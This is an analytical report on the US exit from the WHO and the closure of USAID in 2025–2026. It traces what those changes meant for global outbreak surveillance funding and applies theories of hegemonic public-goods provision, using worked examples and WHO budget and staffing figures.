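# The United States Retreat from Global Health Surveillance: What Happens to Shared Monitoring When Its Main Funder Leaves

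## How the world watches for outbreaks, and how the United States withdrew

Global health surveillance is the continuous testing, data collection and data sharing that lets countries detect outbreaks and track diseases across borders. It depends on clinics, laboratories and health ministries in almost every country, and on the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency that receives their reports. For many years the United States was the WHO's largest funder, and it also paid for disease monitoring in poorer countries through its foreign aid agency, USAID. It closed USAID in 2025 and declared its exit from the WHO complete in January 2026.

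Early warning of an outbreak is a global public good, meaning that it benefits many countries at once, one country's use of it takes nothing from another's, and countries that pay nothing are hard to exclude. In hegemonic provision, one dominant state supplies most of such a good and the others contribute little. This is also fragile provision if a change in that state's priorities can end the supply faster than others can replace it. The American retreat can show how fragile the supply of surveillance was, which matters for other kinds of shared monitoring, including the testing and investigation of advanced AI systems.

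### From a rural clinic to Geneva

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic sees a patient with high fever and unexplained bleeding, then hears of two similar deaths in the same village. It could be Ebola or something much more ordinary, and the nurse cannot tell which by looking. The International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries that is binding under international law, cover what should happen next. WHO's guide to them, *International Health Regulations*, lists the main duties. Countries must be able to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats, and WHO must run a global early warning system.

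The details are in an annex that the WHO's member states amended in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended text. Local health workers must be able to spot illness or death above the level normal for that time and place, and must immediately report any information they have on symptoms, laboratory results, and the number of cases and deaths. So the nurse calls the district health office. District staff confirm the report and judge it urgent if the likely harm is serious or the event is unusual and could spread widely. They also help get a sample to a laboratory.

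Someone then packs the patient's blood and carries it, often over bad roads, to the national laboratory, where technicians test for the most likely viruses. If the result is positive, or the laboratory lacks the right test, it sends part of the sample to a specialised reference laboratory, which checks other laboratories' results and identifies the exact strain. A country without a reference laboratory can use a WHO collaborating centre, an institution elsewhere that supports the WHO's technical work. The detection delay is the time from the first case until a laboratory confirms the outbreak. A week spent waiting for a vehicle adds as much to this delay as a week's backlog in the laboratory.

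National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. For a few diseases, among them smallpox, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, one case is enough to require notification. For a longer list that includes Ebola, officials must always follow a set decision procedure. If the event might be a "public health emergency of international concern", the country's designated contact office must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO uses the information to verify the event and offer help, and generally doesn't share the report with other countries at first. If the affected government refuses help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Its Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the affected government and a committee of experts. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General can declare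 a higher-level "pandemic emergency" if a communicable disease also threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt social or economic life.

The Regulations assign all these duties without settling who pays for them. Each state is to use its existing national structures and resources, with help from the WHO on request and collaboration from other states "to the extent possible". The 2024 amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism but left a later committee to write its terms of reference. On paper, each country therefore pays for the nurse, the district office and the national laboratory from its own budget.

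In practice many poorer countries also had American help. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026), a fact sheet from an American health policy research organisation, counts more than 50 countries with formal US health security partnerships in 2024, up from 17 in 2014. The money went to improving surveillance and laboratory systems, training epidemiologists and making laboratories safer. This supported the clinic and laboratory stages but did not amount to paying their wages and running costs. Dependence on American money is clearest in transport. When the US government halted USAID projects in early 2025, the money for moving some samples stopped, and some contact tracers, who find people a patient may have infected, lost their phone plans.

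Further along the chain, American government experts and resources supported reference laboratory work in WHO collaborating centres, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). The last stage, the WHO's own early warning work, ran on membership fees and donations. The American share varied too much between stages for a single percentage to describe it. A cut at one stage can stop the whole chain even when most of the others still have money, because a staffed clinic and a working laboratory cannot confirm a case if nobody carries the sample between them.

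### What the WHO, USAID and the CDC each did

The WHO, founded in 1948, sets standards, advises governments and coordinates international responses to emergencies. KFF notes that it does not generally pay for health services inside countries. Its income comes mainly from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are membership fees that states owe under an agreed formula, which takes account of national income and population. Voluntary contributions are given by choice by governments, foundations or individuals, usually for purposes the donor picks. Assessed contributions once made up most of the WHO's income, but by 2024–2025 voluntary contributions supplied 83 percent.

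The difference matters for surveillance because the WHO can spend most assessed money wherever it is needed, including on permanent functions that no donor has chosen to sponsor. Donors can stop giving voluntary money without breaking any rule. The United States gave both kinds, which together made up 15.6 percent of the WHO's revenue in 2022–2023. Its assessment was for many years 22 percent of all members' fees, the maximum rate.

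USAID hired contractors and non-profit organisations, known as implementing partners, to run projects in individual countries. American money paid for things like sample transport through these projects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency, contributed scientists and laboratory expertise, and took part in the same health security programmes as USAID. The departments of State, Defense and Agriculture also took part, and the National Security Council coordinated the work. American officials also worked day to day inside WHO offices.

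These channels were separate, and different decisions in 2025 affected them. Leaving the WHO ended US fees, donations and staff secondments to the organization. The aid freeze stopped the USAID projects. The CDC survived both decisions but lost its official place in the WHO's committees and working groups.

### The withdrawal, January 2025 to January 2026

President Donald Trump signed two relevant orders on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14155, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), announced that the country intended to leave. It directed officials to pause all funding to the WHO, recall government staff and contractors working with it "in any capacity", and find other partners to take over its necessary activities. It also ended US participation in talks on a new pandemic agreement and on the amended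 Regulations. The United Nations received the formal notice two days later, and the WHO (2025) gives 22 January 2026 as the date the withdrawal would take effect.

The other order, number 14169, concerned all foreign aid. It paused new commitments and payments for 90 days while agencies reviewed each programme, according to a summary by NAFSA, an association for international education. Four days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio extended the halt to work already under way, and USAID issued its own notice to carry out his directive, according to Pub K Group, a company that follows government contracting. Many of the organisations doing health security work then let staff go.

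On 4 February the State Department issued a limited waiver for "life-saving services". It covered detecting and rapidly responding to outbreaks of diseases that could cause a pandemic or affect American security, such as mpox and H5N1 influenza. According to KFF, organisations struggled to get permission to restart, and those that did restart had difficulty getting paid. The waiver was also written for outbreaks in progress, but much of surveillance consists of keeping staff and equipment ready in places where nobody has yet noticed an outbreak.

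The review ended early. On 10 March Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts, and would move roughly 1,000 others to the State Department, as Moon (2025) reported in *US Officially Cancelling 83% of Programs at USAID, Rubio Says*. That figure is a share of the number of programmes, not of their dollar value. Working from a leaked list of terminated awards, the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, estimated early on that the cancellations made up somewhere over 34 percent of USAID's programming, though this involved a good deal of guesswork. On 28 March the administration told Congress that it would dissolve the agency, and in July 2025 USAID closed and its remaining programmes passed to the State Department.

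That same month the government rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. In a joint statement that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published on 18 July, it objected that the amendments enlarged the WHO's authority and would have bound the United States whether or not it left the organisation. It is unclear how far the rejection goes. The statement covers only the amendments, so the country would still be bound by the older text, including its duty to notify. KFF, however, understands the administration to be refusing to be bound by the Regulations at all. The amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 countries.

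On 22 January 2026 the administration announced that the United States had left the WHO. By then, according to an HHS fact sheet, all funding had ended, all staff had come home, and hundreds of joint activities had been stopped or suspended. The break may not have been total. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that CDC scientists had joined the WHO's 2025 consultation on the seasonal influenza vaccine, and that a senior official suggested something similar might continue in 2026.

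### The dispute over unpaid dues

Whether the United States has legally left the WHO is a separate question. The WHO's constitution has no provision for withdrawal, so when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country meets its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". That condition is still in the U.S. Code. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that governs the WHO, accepted it, giving the United States a right that no other member has.

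By January 2026 the one-year notice period had ended, and the United States still owed its fees for 2024 and 2025. Published figures for the debt differ by about a factor of two. Fletcher gives $260.6 million, or $130.3 million for each year, and CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives $278 million. Just Security's legal analysis, *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, gives at least $133 million because it counts only $65 million for each year. The higher figures fit better with the government's own accounts, since the HHS fact sheet puts the average annual fee at about $111 million, or $222 million for two years. Part of the debt predates the decision to leave, because the Biden administration left office without paying the 2024 fee. The United States has often paid United Nations agencies late.

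The State Department refused to pay anything before withdrawing, saying the WHO's failures had already cost American taxpayers too much. An administration official gave the Associated Press a more legal argument, published by Fortune (2026), that the country had no obligation to pay *before* it left. The 1948 text sets no date for payment, which gives this argument some support. But the payment clause begins "provided, however", which normally introduces a condition, and Just Security's analysis reads it as one. The analysis cites a 1947 Senate hearing at which the chair of the foreign relations committee explained that the payment rule was meant to keep an American departure from abruptly upsetting the WHO's finances. In an NPR report on the website of Michigan Public (2026), the health law scholar Lawrence Gostin calls leaving without payment "unlawful", while Brett Schaefer of the American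 Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers departure entirely within a sovereign country's rights.

The WHO's members have avoided a confrontation over the American withdrawal. The organisation's executive board took no position when it met in February 2026, and Israel, which regards the exit as final, was the only one of the board's 34 members to speak about it, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of the Assembly agreed without debate to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the WHO still regards the United States as a member because the country has not met the terms for withdrawal it set for itself in 1948 (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*).

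For surveillance, the failure of the safeguard matters more than the legal status of the withdrawal. The drafters of the 1948 condition foresaw that a sudden American exit would damage the WHO and wrote a rule to limit the damage, but the rule had no one to enforce it. Gostin saw no pending lawsuit or movement in Congress that could hold the president to it, and losing a vote is a weak penalty for a government that has stopped attending.

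### The administration's reasons and the WHO's replies

The January 2025 order gives four reasons for leaving the WHO: its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states, and the size of the American bill. Documents from January 2026 give more detail on these reasons. The WHO responded in a statement on 24 January 2026.

The most specific complaint is about COVID-19. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) charges that the WHO was late to declare an emergency, praised China's response despite signs that China was suppressing information, played down transmission by people without symptoms, and was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air. It also faults the WHO's report on the virus's origins for rejecting the possibility that scientists created it, even though China had withheld relevant data. Rubio and the health secretary,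 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went further in a joint statement HHS released the same day, accusing the WHO of obstructing the flow of information and then concealing its failures.

The WHO (2026) replied that it asked China for information on 31 December 2019, immediately after the first reports from Wuhan, and had alerted the world before China reported its first death on 11 January 2020. On 30 January, when the Director-General declared an emergency, fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China. The WHO also said it never recommended lockdowns or mandates for masks or vaccines, and conceded that no organisation "got everything right".

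The chronology is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, but a weaker one to the charge of delay. Thirty days passed between the first reports and the declaration, and whether that was slow depends on what the WHO could have known in mid-January. The statement does not address the complaints about airborne spread, transmission without symptoms or the praise for China. Those complaints also come from outside the administration. Peter Singer, a Canadian physician and former adviser to the Director-General, wanted the United States to stay in the WHO, but he has argued that its decisions on the pandemic's origins and on how the virus spreads contributed to controversy and appear to have damaged trust, even where they were scientifically defensible.

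Rubio and Kennedy questioned the WHO's independence, describing an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". The WHO denied this and said it serves its 194 member states impartially. Neither side offered much evidence. KFF identifies a deeper problem than any one country's influence. The WHO is both a technical agency with scientific expertise and a political body in which governments bargain, and its staff depend on those governments for information and money. On reform, the WHO replied that it had strengthened its work after several reviews of its pandemic performance. KFF agrees that it has made some internal changes but still lists a cumbersome, decentralised bureaucracy among its problems. Many of the remaining member governments also want more reform.

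The complaint about money has some basis, since the United States plainly paid more than most members. The WHO's January statement does not address the American share. The order calls the payments "unfairly onerous" and says that China, with three times the population, pays nearly 90 percent less. According to the HHS fact sheet, the United States in recent years paid an average of $111 million a year in fees and about $570 million in voluntary contributions.

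The same averages also weaken the charge of unfairness. About 84 percent of the money was voluntary. Successive American governments gave it largely for purposes they had picked, and could have reduced it without leaving. The formula for the compulsory part already capped what the richest member paid. The comparison with China has also quickly become outdated. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that China had become the largest payer of assessed contributions by June 2026. China's voluntary giving, however, stayed low.

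*Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid* (Federal Register, 2025), the order on aid, mainly criticizes an aid "industry" that it describes as out of line with American interests and often opposed to American values. In March 2025, Rubio combined this complaint with the other charge against foreign aid, that it was wasteful. He wrote in a post, quoted in CBS News's *Secretary of state says 83% of USAID programs are being canceled*, that the cancelled contracts had spent tens of billions of dollars in ways that did not serve the national interest and sometimes harmed it. There is some evidence that American aid for disease monitoring was useful. KFF reports that countries in the American partnerships improved in 9 of 15 technical areas between 2018 and 2023, and that average outbreak response times fell. KFF credits American investment for this but does not compare these countries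 with those outside the partnerships, so some of the gain may have come from elsewhere, including the general scramble to prepare after COVID-19.

### The attempt of 2020

Trump had also tried to withdraw the United States from the WHO during his first term. He suspended funding in the spring of 2020 and, on 6 July, gave the twelve months' notice required for withdrawal. Joe Biden retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, the day of his inauguration. Trump revoked that retraction in an order he signed on his own inauguration day, 20 January 2025.

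American law made such swings easy. Congress has not set aside a specific sum for the WHO in its yearly spending acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. It funds broader accounts, and the executive branch decides how much of that money the WHO receives. Voluntary contributions fell to $105 million in the 2020 fiscal year and rose to $694 million in 2022. The change of president does not explain all of that increase, because giving also rises in emergencies and the 2022 total includes money for the pandemic response. But membership itself had depended on the result of an election, and anyone planning a laboratory network around American support had four years to prepare for the risk of losing it.

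In 2022 the WHO's members agreed in principle to rely less on earmarked gifts. They have since approved two successive 20 percent increases in assessed contributions, with the goal of covering half of the WHO's programme budget that way by 2030. KFF attributes the change to the WHO's complaint that its funding was unpredictable and inflexible, and does not mention fear of another American exit. The United States gave its second notice of withdrawal in January 2025, during the first of the two budget periods with higher contributions.

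## What theories of public goods predict when the main provider leaves

Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about what happens to an international public good when the state that pays for most of it stops paying. Most of them were writing about trade and money, and about a dominant state that had become too weak to continue. Their theories need some adapting to fit disease surveillance after 2025, because surveillance is a different kind of good and the United States withdrew while it could still afford to pay.

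### Kindleberger on the 1930s

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger asked why the slump that began in 1929 spread so far and lasted so long. He argued that the world economy is unstable unless some country steadies it, and that no country did so between the wars. This meant keeping a market open for goods that other countries were desperate to sell, lending abroad during downturns, and supplying cash in a financial panic. Britain had done this until 1913. Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* (2012) quotes his line that by 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". In 1931 a banking crisis in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, spread to Berlin and then to London and New York because nobody dealt with it while it was small.

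Britain was no longer able to lead, and the United States was able but unwilling. The American retreat of 2025 also reflected a loss of will, since payments to the WHO had been roughly 0.01 percent of federal spending and the administration never said that the country could not afford them.

A main provider usually loses capacity over years, and other governments can see it coming, but it can lose the will to contribute after one election. A loss of will is also easier to reverse, as Biden showed in 2021, so other governments may wait rather than build a permanent replacement for something the next president might restore. A state that leaves by choice is also still strong enough to obstruct those that stay.

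Kindleberger expected later generations of Americans to be less willing to lead. He hoped that the United States would resume leadership, that Europe would take over, or that international institutions would gain real authority. He thought the last outcome was the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. The political scientist Joseph Nye used the term "Kindleberger Trap" for the gap that opens when no great power can act as stabiliser. The Center for Global Development blog post *Escaping the Kindleberger Trap* applies the term to health after the American exit. According to the post, China will matter more but probably won't fill the major funding gaps, and Britain and France were cutting their own aid at the same time.

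### Why one state may pay for everyone

Kindleberger used terms from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which apply to groups of any kind. In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from a good that it would be willing to pay for all of it alone. The others can free ride, which means benefiting while someone else pays. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for each member to notice whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. In a very large group, nobody notices one member's contribution, so members contribute only if they face individual rewards or punishments.

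Olson also gave a test for whether a member will pay alone. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the full cost if F is greater than C/V.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network of laboratories costs $8 million a year, about what the global measles laboratory network spends. One large state values the network at $20 million and ten smaller states value it at $3 million each, so the total value, V, is $50 million. The large state's fraction of V is 20/50, or 40 percent, and C/V is 8/50, or 16 percent. The large state pays the whole cost and is still $12 million better off, while the others get $30 million in benefits without paying.

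Then a new government in the large state decides the network is worth only 5. V falls to 35, the large state's fraction falls to 14 percent, and C/V rises to 23 percent, so it stops paying. No smaller state will take over, because each would pay 8 for a network worth 3 to it. The network closes even though its total value to the eleven states is more than four times its cost.

Any three of the smaller states could still save the network. Together they value it at 9, so they could split the cost and each come out a third of a unit ahead. Three states form the minimum coalition, the smallest group that would gain by paying together even if nobody else contributed. But a smaller state outside the coalition gets the full 3 for free, nine times what a member gains. Of the 120 possible three-state coalitions among the ten, each state prefers the 84 that leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of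 Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a second collective action problem inside the first, perhaps complicated by a feeling that the free riders are benefiting unfairly.

If all ten states split the bill, each would pay only 0.8. But if one drops out, the other nine lose very little by covering its share, and a state that knows this has an incentive to drop out. Enforceable contracts might not solve the problem either. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, modelled people who have complete information and can make binding agreements, and found that they all end up cooperating only in some cases.

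Olson noticed that the largest member of a small group tends to carry a disproportionate share of the cost of a shared good, which he called a surprising "exploitation" of the great by the small. He suggested that this might help explain why large countries paid so much towards the United Nations and NATO. The Trump administration's complaint about "unfairly onerous" payments to the WHO describes much the same pattern. In Olson's account, though, the large state pays because it gains from doing so, and the smaller ones contribute little because they already have more of the good than they would have bought themselves.

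### How a dominant state's decline could help

Kindleberger's pessimism depends on the remaining states being unable to act together. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, thought this assumption was probably wrong. He used simple formal models to show that a dominant state's decline can leave the group better off as a whole, with costs and benefits better distributed, than when that state was at its strongest.

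A dominant provider buys only as much of a good as suits itself. In the laboratory example, suppose a second set of laboratories would cost another 8 and be worth 6 to the large state and 1 to each of the ten smaller states, for a total of 16, twice the cost. The large state will not pay 8 for something worth 6 to it, and the smaller states are used to leaving laboratories to the large one, so nobody builds them. The group's net gain stays at 42, the 50 that the first network is worth minus its cost of 8.

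Now suppose the large state declines because the others catch up with it. It values the first network at 5, but each smaller state now values it at 4.5, so the total is still 50. No state will pay for the network alone, so the eleven governments have to negotiate. If they agree on a common budget, with each paying in proportion to its benefit, they will want the second set of laboratories too, provided these are still worth 16 to the group. They then spend 16 on laboratories worth 66, and their net gain rises from 42 to 50.

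This result requires the negotiations to succeed and the benefits to shift from the large state to the others. The closure of USAID did not make poorer countries richer or laboratory tests more valuable to them. In the original example, where only the large state's valuation changes, the group can gain at most 27 from the first network. That figure uses the government's new valuation, but its citizens may be just as exposed to Ebola as before. If they are, and the smaller states manage to pay for the network, the state that left receives for free the same benefit it used to pay 8 for.

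Later modellers kept Snidal's conclusion but changed the reasoning. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, considered his own defence of it ill-founded and built another model that supported it. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, then let the states play repeatedly, so that they could punish a free rider in later rounds. In each round the leading state picks a coalition and asks every member for the same level of effort, *a*. A member of size *w* that agrees receives:

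what the others produce + *w* × *a*^*b* − *a*^*c*

Here *b* lies between 0 and 1 and *c* is greater than 1, so each extra bit of effort produces less and costs more. The same effort costs small and large states equally but produces less when a small state makes it, so a demanding leader may drive small states away. Stone and colleagues found that a very large leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leader forms a broad one whose members contribute less. Participation generally grew as the leader became weaker. For surveillance, this would mean replacing one large contribution with many modest ones, which may or may not be enough.

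### Whether institutions outlive their founder

The political scientist Robert Keohane gave a different reason for optimism in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that international regimes, the rules and institutions through which governments cooperate, are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive in conditions that would have been too poor to start them. In the laboratory example, the hard part was deciding who would pay. An organisation with a list of members, a fee formula and a yearly meeting has already settled much of that question. The WHO's members, for example, already had a formula for dividing the bill when they approved higher assessed contributions.

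Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, used a formal model to reach a similar conclusion about trade. In each period the leading country can keep the rules it inherits, drop them, or pay to restore them. Only a country far larger than the rest will pay to set up rules. A less dominant leader may still keep existing ones, because it expects to lose its lead one day and will then want their protection. It will do so only if governments are patient, leadership changes hands often, and the cost of setting up the rules is neither too low nor too high. When restoring the rules costs little, leaders drop them and later leaders bring them back.

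American membership of the WHO has followed a similar cycle since 2020, though the changes came from US elections rather than from a new country taking the lead. A president can restore membership fairly easily, but restarting a laboratory whose staff have left is much harder. Keohane's argument is weaker here because a laboratory, unlike a rule, usually can't survive a year without funding.

The history of the world economy after 1970 does not settle the matter. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, observed that the system had "clearly not collapsed", despite slower growth and unstable oil prices and exchange rates. Keohane would expect this if American power had declined. But Russett (1985), in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony*, argued that American control over outcomes had not declined much. If so, the system's survival is little evidence of how it would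 fare without a dominant state. Russett also thought that many of the goods the United States supplied had mainly benefited itself. If this is true of surveillance, Washington should keep the parts it finds most useful. The participation of CDC scientists in the WHO's influenza vaccine consultation in 2025 is a small piece of evidence for this.

By the end of the 1980s critics had attacked most of the theory's assumptions. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, grouped their objections into doubts about whether a dominant state prefers free trade, whether free trade is a public good, and whether supplying it takes a privileged group. Gowa argued that the critics overstated their case. In her view the old assumptions captured real obstacles to cooperation, because each state's best choice depends on what others do and states have different information. She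 thought the theory's worst flaw was its neglect of politics between states that have no government above them.

The objection about public goods partly applies to surveillance, because governments can withhold virus samples and data, although they can't keep a country from benefiting when others contain an outbreak early. Gowa's point about information also applies, since a government considering paying for a laboratory abroad can't easily tell how well the laboratory works or whether another donor is about to fund it.

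*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on American departures. It covers 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States left a multilateral institution or abandoned its commitment to one. An exit removes resources and damages the institution's legitimacy. Heinkelmann-Wild expected institutions to cope better if other powerful states remained and were willing to lead, or if the institution had substantial capacities and legitimacy of its own. He expected them to cope worse if the problem could not be solved without the United States, as with carbon emissions. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of survival, supported these expectations.

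Outcomes varied widely. UNESCO and UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, went into severe financial crisis, while the members of the Paris climate agreement strengthened its provisions. The Trump administration also pressured countries that continued to work with UNRWA. Heinkelmann-Wild cites the WHO as an example of resilience, but this refers to the 2020 withdrawal, which Biden reversed before it took effect. The study also examines whether institutions survive, and an organisation can keep its members and meetings while the laboratories it relies on close.

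### Why spending in rich countries can't fill every gap

In the laboratory example, a dollar from any country adds the same amount to the public good. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some goods work differently. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so raising the wall anywhere else achieves nothing. Protection on the island is a weakest-link good, meaning that its level depends on the poorest performer. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, later applied the idea to disease eradication. Smallpox could spread again from any country that still had it, so eradication depended on the last country to get rid of it.

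Surveillance is partly a weakest-link good. Suppose nine countries can confirm an Ebola outbreak in 10 days and a tenth needs 60. If the nine cut their time to 5 days, the world is just as exposed as before to an outbreak that starts in the tenth. A new laboratory in Denmark does not help a clinic in the tenth country that has no way to send off a blood sample.

Countries can share other parts of the system. One reference laboratory can serve a whole region, and scientists only need to invent a diagnostic test once. Rich countries can also test arriving travellers and catch an outbreak that the country of origin missed, but only after it has spread.

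On Hirshleifer's island, people have less reason to free ride because anyone who builds a low wall floods along with the neighbours. But that assumes everyone can afford a wall, and many poor countries cannot afford the laboratories they need. Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for them, but each would prefer that another did, so the free-riding problem returns. While the United States was paying, the others could mostly avoid deciding who should. Now a dollar that Germany adds replaces a dollar that Washington cut only if it reaches a place with the same gap.

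### Measuring fragile provision

How fragile provision is depends on three things that researchers can measure: the provider's share of the funding, the notice it gives, and the time others need to replace it. If replacement takes longer than the notice period, a rough estimate of the loss is:

share × (replacement time − notice)

Suppose a network gets 80 percent of its money from one donor, the donor gives one month's notice, and finding a replacement takes 13 months from that notice. The network loses 80 percent of its income for a year, or 9.6 months of normal spending. If the donor's share were 15 percent, the loss would be 1.8 months of spending, which savings might cover. With 13 months' notice, the network would lose no income.

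Notice should be measured to the date the money stops, not the legal date of departure. The WHO formally had a year's notice, but by this measure it had almost none, because the order to withdraw also directed officials to pause funding. USAID's projects had only days of notice.

If a donor's tenth of the budget pays for all the sample transport, a formula based on budget share will badly understate the damage when that donor leaves. Researchers therefore need to measure dependence at each stage of surveillance.

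Replacement time is the hardest of the three to estimate. A new donor has to approve a budget, sign contracts and hire people, and trained technicians may have found other jobs by then. Some governments may also delay, hoping the United States will return.

### What the evidence could show

Almost all of these theories allow for an initial drop in surveillance, but they differ on what should happen next. If Kindleberger was right, funding should fall by roughly the amount the United States used to pay and then stay low, with the worst losses where the American share was largest. If a few other countries quickly replaced the lost funding, that would be evidence against his theory.

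Snidal's argument allows for a recovery once the remaining states see that nobody else will pay. The work of Stone and colleagues suggests more specifically that there should be more contributors than before, each giving a fairly small amount. Testing this prediction requires counting the contributors as well as the money. If one new dominant donor replaced the lost funding, the system would be almost as fragile as it was before.

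Keohane's argument implies that some institutions should survive the American withdrawal better than others. The WHO has its own rules, staff and compulsory fees, so it should survive in some form. A network that existed only through American contracts could disappear even if it was cheap and useful. If such networks survived about as well as the WHO's own programmes, then institutions matter less than Keohane thought.

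Spending alone doesn't measure whether the world still detects outbreaks in time. Because surveillance is partly a weakest-link good, total funding could recover while detection delays grow in a few poor countries. If much of the aid was wasted, as the Trump administration claims, detection should barely change even though budgets fall sharply. Outbreak records can help decide between these predictions, but large outbreaks are few and vary widely, so one slow detection could be bad luck.

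The cuts are also less than two years old. A laboratory can close within weeks of losing its funding, while governments may need years to agree on who should pay for a new one, and the WHO's own plan for higher fees runs until 2030. The early evidence will therefore tend to favour Kindleberger, even if Snidal or Keohane turns out to be right.

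## What budget and staffing records show was lost

Before 2025 the United States provided a moderate share of the WHO's income, but a much larger share of the funding for its emergency work. The American share of 15.6 percent in 2022–2023 came to $1.284 billion, according to WHO's *United States of America*, a profile last updated in December 2024. Other published figures range from 14 to about 20 percent, partly because they cover different years and divide by different totals.

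The WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) is more useful for assessing surveillance. The United States gave $447 million that year, or 16 percent of voluntary contributions to the WHO's programme budget. Of this, $171 million was for outbreak and crisis response, which was 24 percent of what all donors gave for that purpose and 44 percent of what governments gave. No American money went into the two accounts that hold the WHO's more flexible donations, whereas Britain put $189 million of its $240 million into one of them. An American exit would therefore cut funding for the programmes that American officials had chosen, and the WHO had little flexible money to replace it.

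These are accounting figures and may overstate the cash received. The WHO generally records a donation as revenue once both sides have signed a binding agreement. In 2024 it added $335 million to its allowance for donations it might never collect, compared with $5 million the year before.

Some emergency work depended far more heavily on the United States. American money covered up to 40 percent of many large emergency operations and more than 80 percent of "readiness functions" in the WHO's European office, according to an internal WHO budget document from early 2025 quoted in *WHO chief asks countries to push Washington to reconsider its withdrawal*, an Associated Press story in Daily Excelsior.

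### The WHO before and after the exit

*Crucial WHO Health Emergency Response Faces Budget Cut of 25%* (Cullinan, 2025) reported in early February 2025 that Washington had frozen funds it had already committed. By the end of March, the WHO counted much of this money as lost. It had removed $259 million in unspent American donations, including $100 million for emergency operations, from its 2024–2025 financing, according to *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (WHO, 2025). It had also stopped expecting $261 million in American fees for those two years. Together, these losses equalled nearly 8 percent of its total budget.

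The WHO still had 96 percent of the money for its base budget, which covers its regular work. But donors had tied most of that money to particular projects, so the WHO could not use it to pay other staff. Even after it restricted travel, purchasing and hiring, it was $317 million short for salaries in 2025. Half of that gap was at headquarters and $63 million was in the African region.

| | Before | After | Change |
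|---|---|---|---|
| Base budget, two years | $4.97 billion (2024–2025) | $4.27 billion (2026–2027) | −14% |
| Membership fees, one year | $578 million (2025, with the US) | $537 million (2026, without the US) | −7% |
| Staff | 9,401 (January 2025) | 8,569 (end of 2025) | −9% |
| Emergency appeal, one year | about $1.5 billion (2025) | $1 billion (2026) | −33% |

Many reports say the WHO's 2026–2027 budget was cut by 21 percent. That figure, which appears in the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025), compares the new budget with the $5.3 billion the WHO first proposed. The Center for Global Development compares the new budget with the previous one and finds a 14 percent cut. The WHO partly shielded the African region, whose budget ended up 14 percent below its own first proposal.

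The fee figures come from draft calculations in WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), which left out the American share instead of dividing it among the other members. The United States paid nothing for 2025, so the WHO could realistically expect only the $448 million in fees that the other members owed that year. Its expected fee income rose by a fifth from that amount in 2026.

Staff numbers were still falling at the end of 2025. The WHO had projected 7,030 staff by June 2026, a quarter fewer than in January 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *WHO to Cut Over 2,000 Jobs by Mid-2026 Amid Funding Gap* (2025). The count of 8,569 in Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts* was taken about halfway through the cuts. Neither figure includes consultants, and the WHO's report on the cuts gave no projected number of them, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting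 Up to 28% of Staff by June 2026*. The figures therefore overstate the loss if consultants took over the work of departing staff, or understate it if the WHO let its consultants go first.

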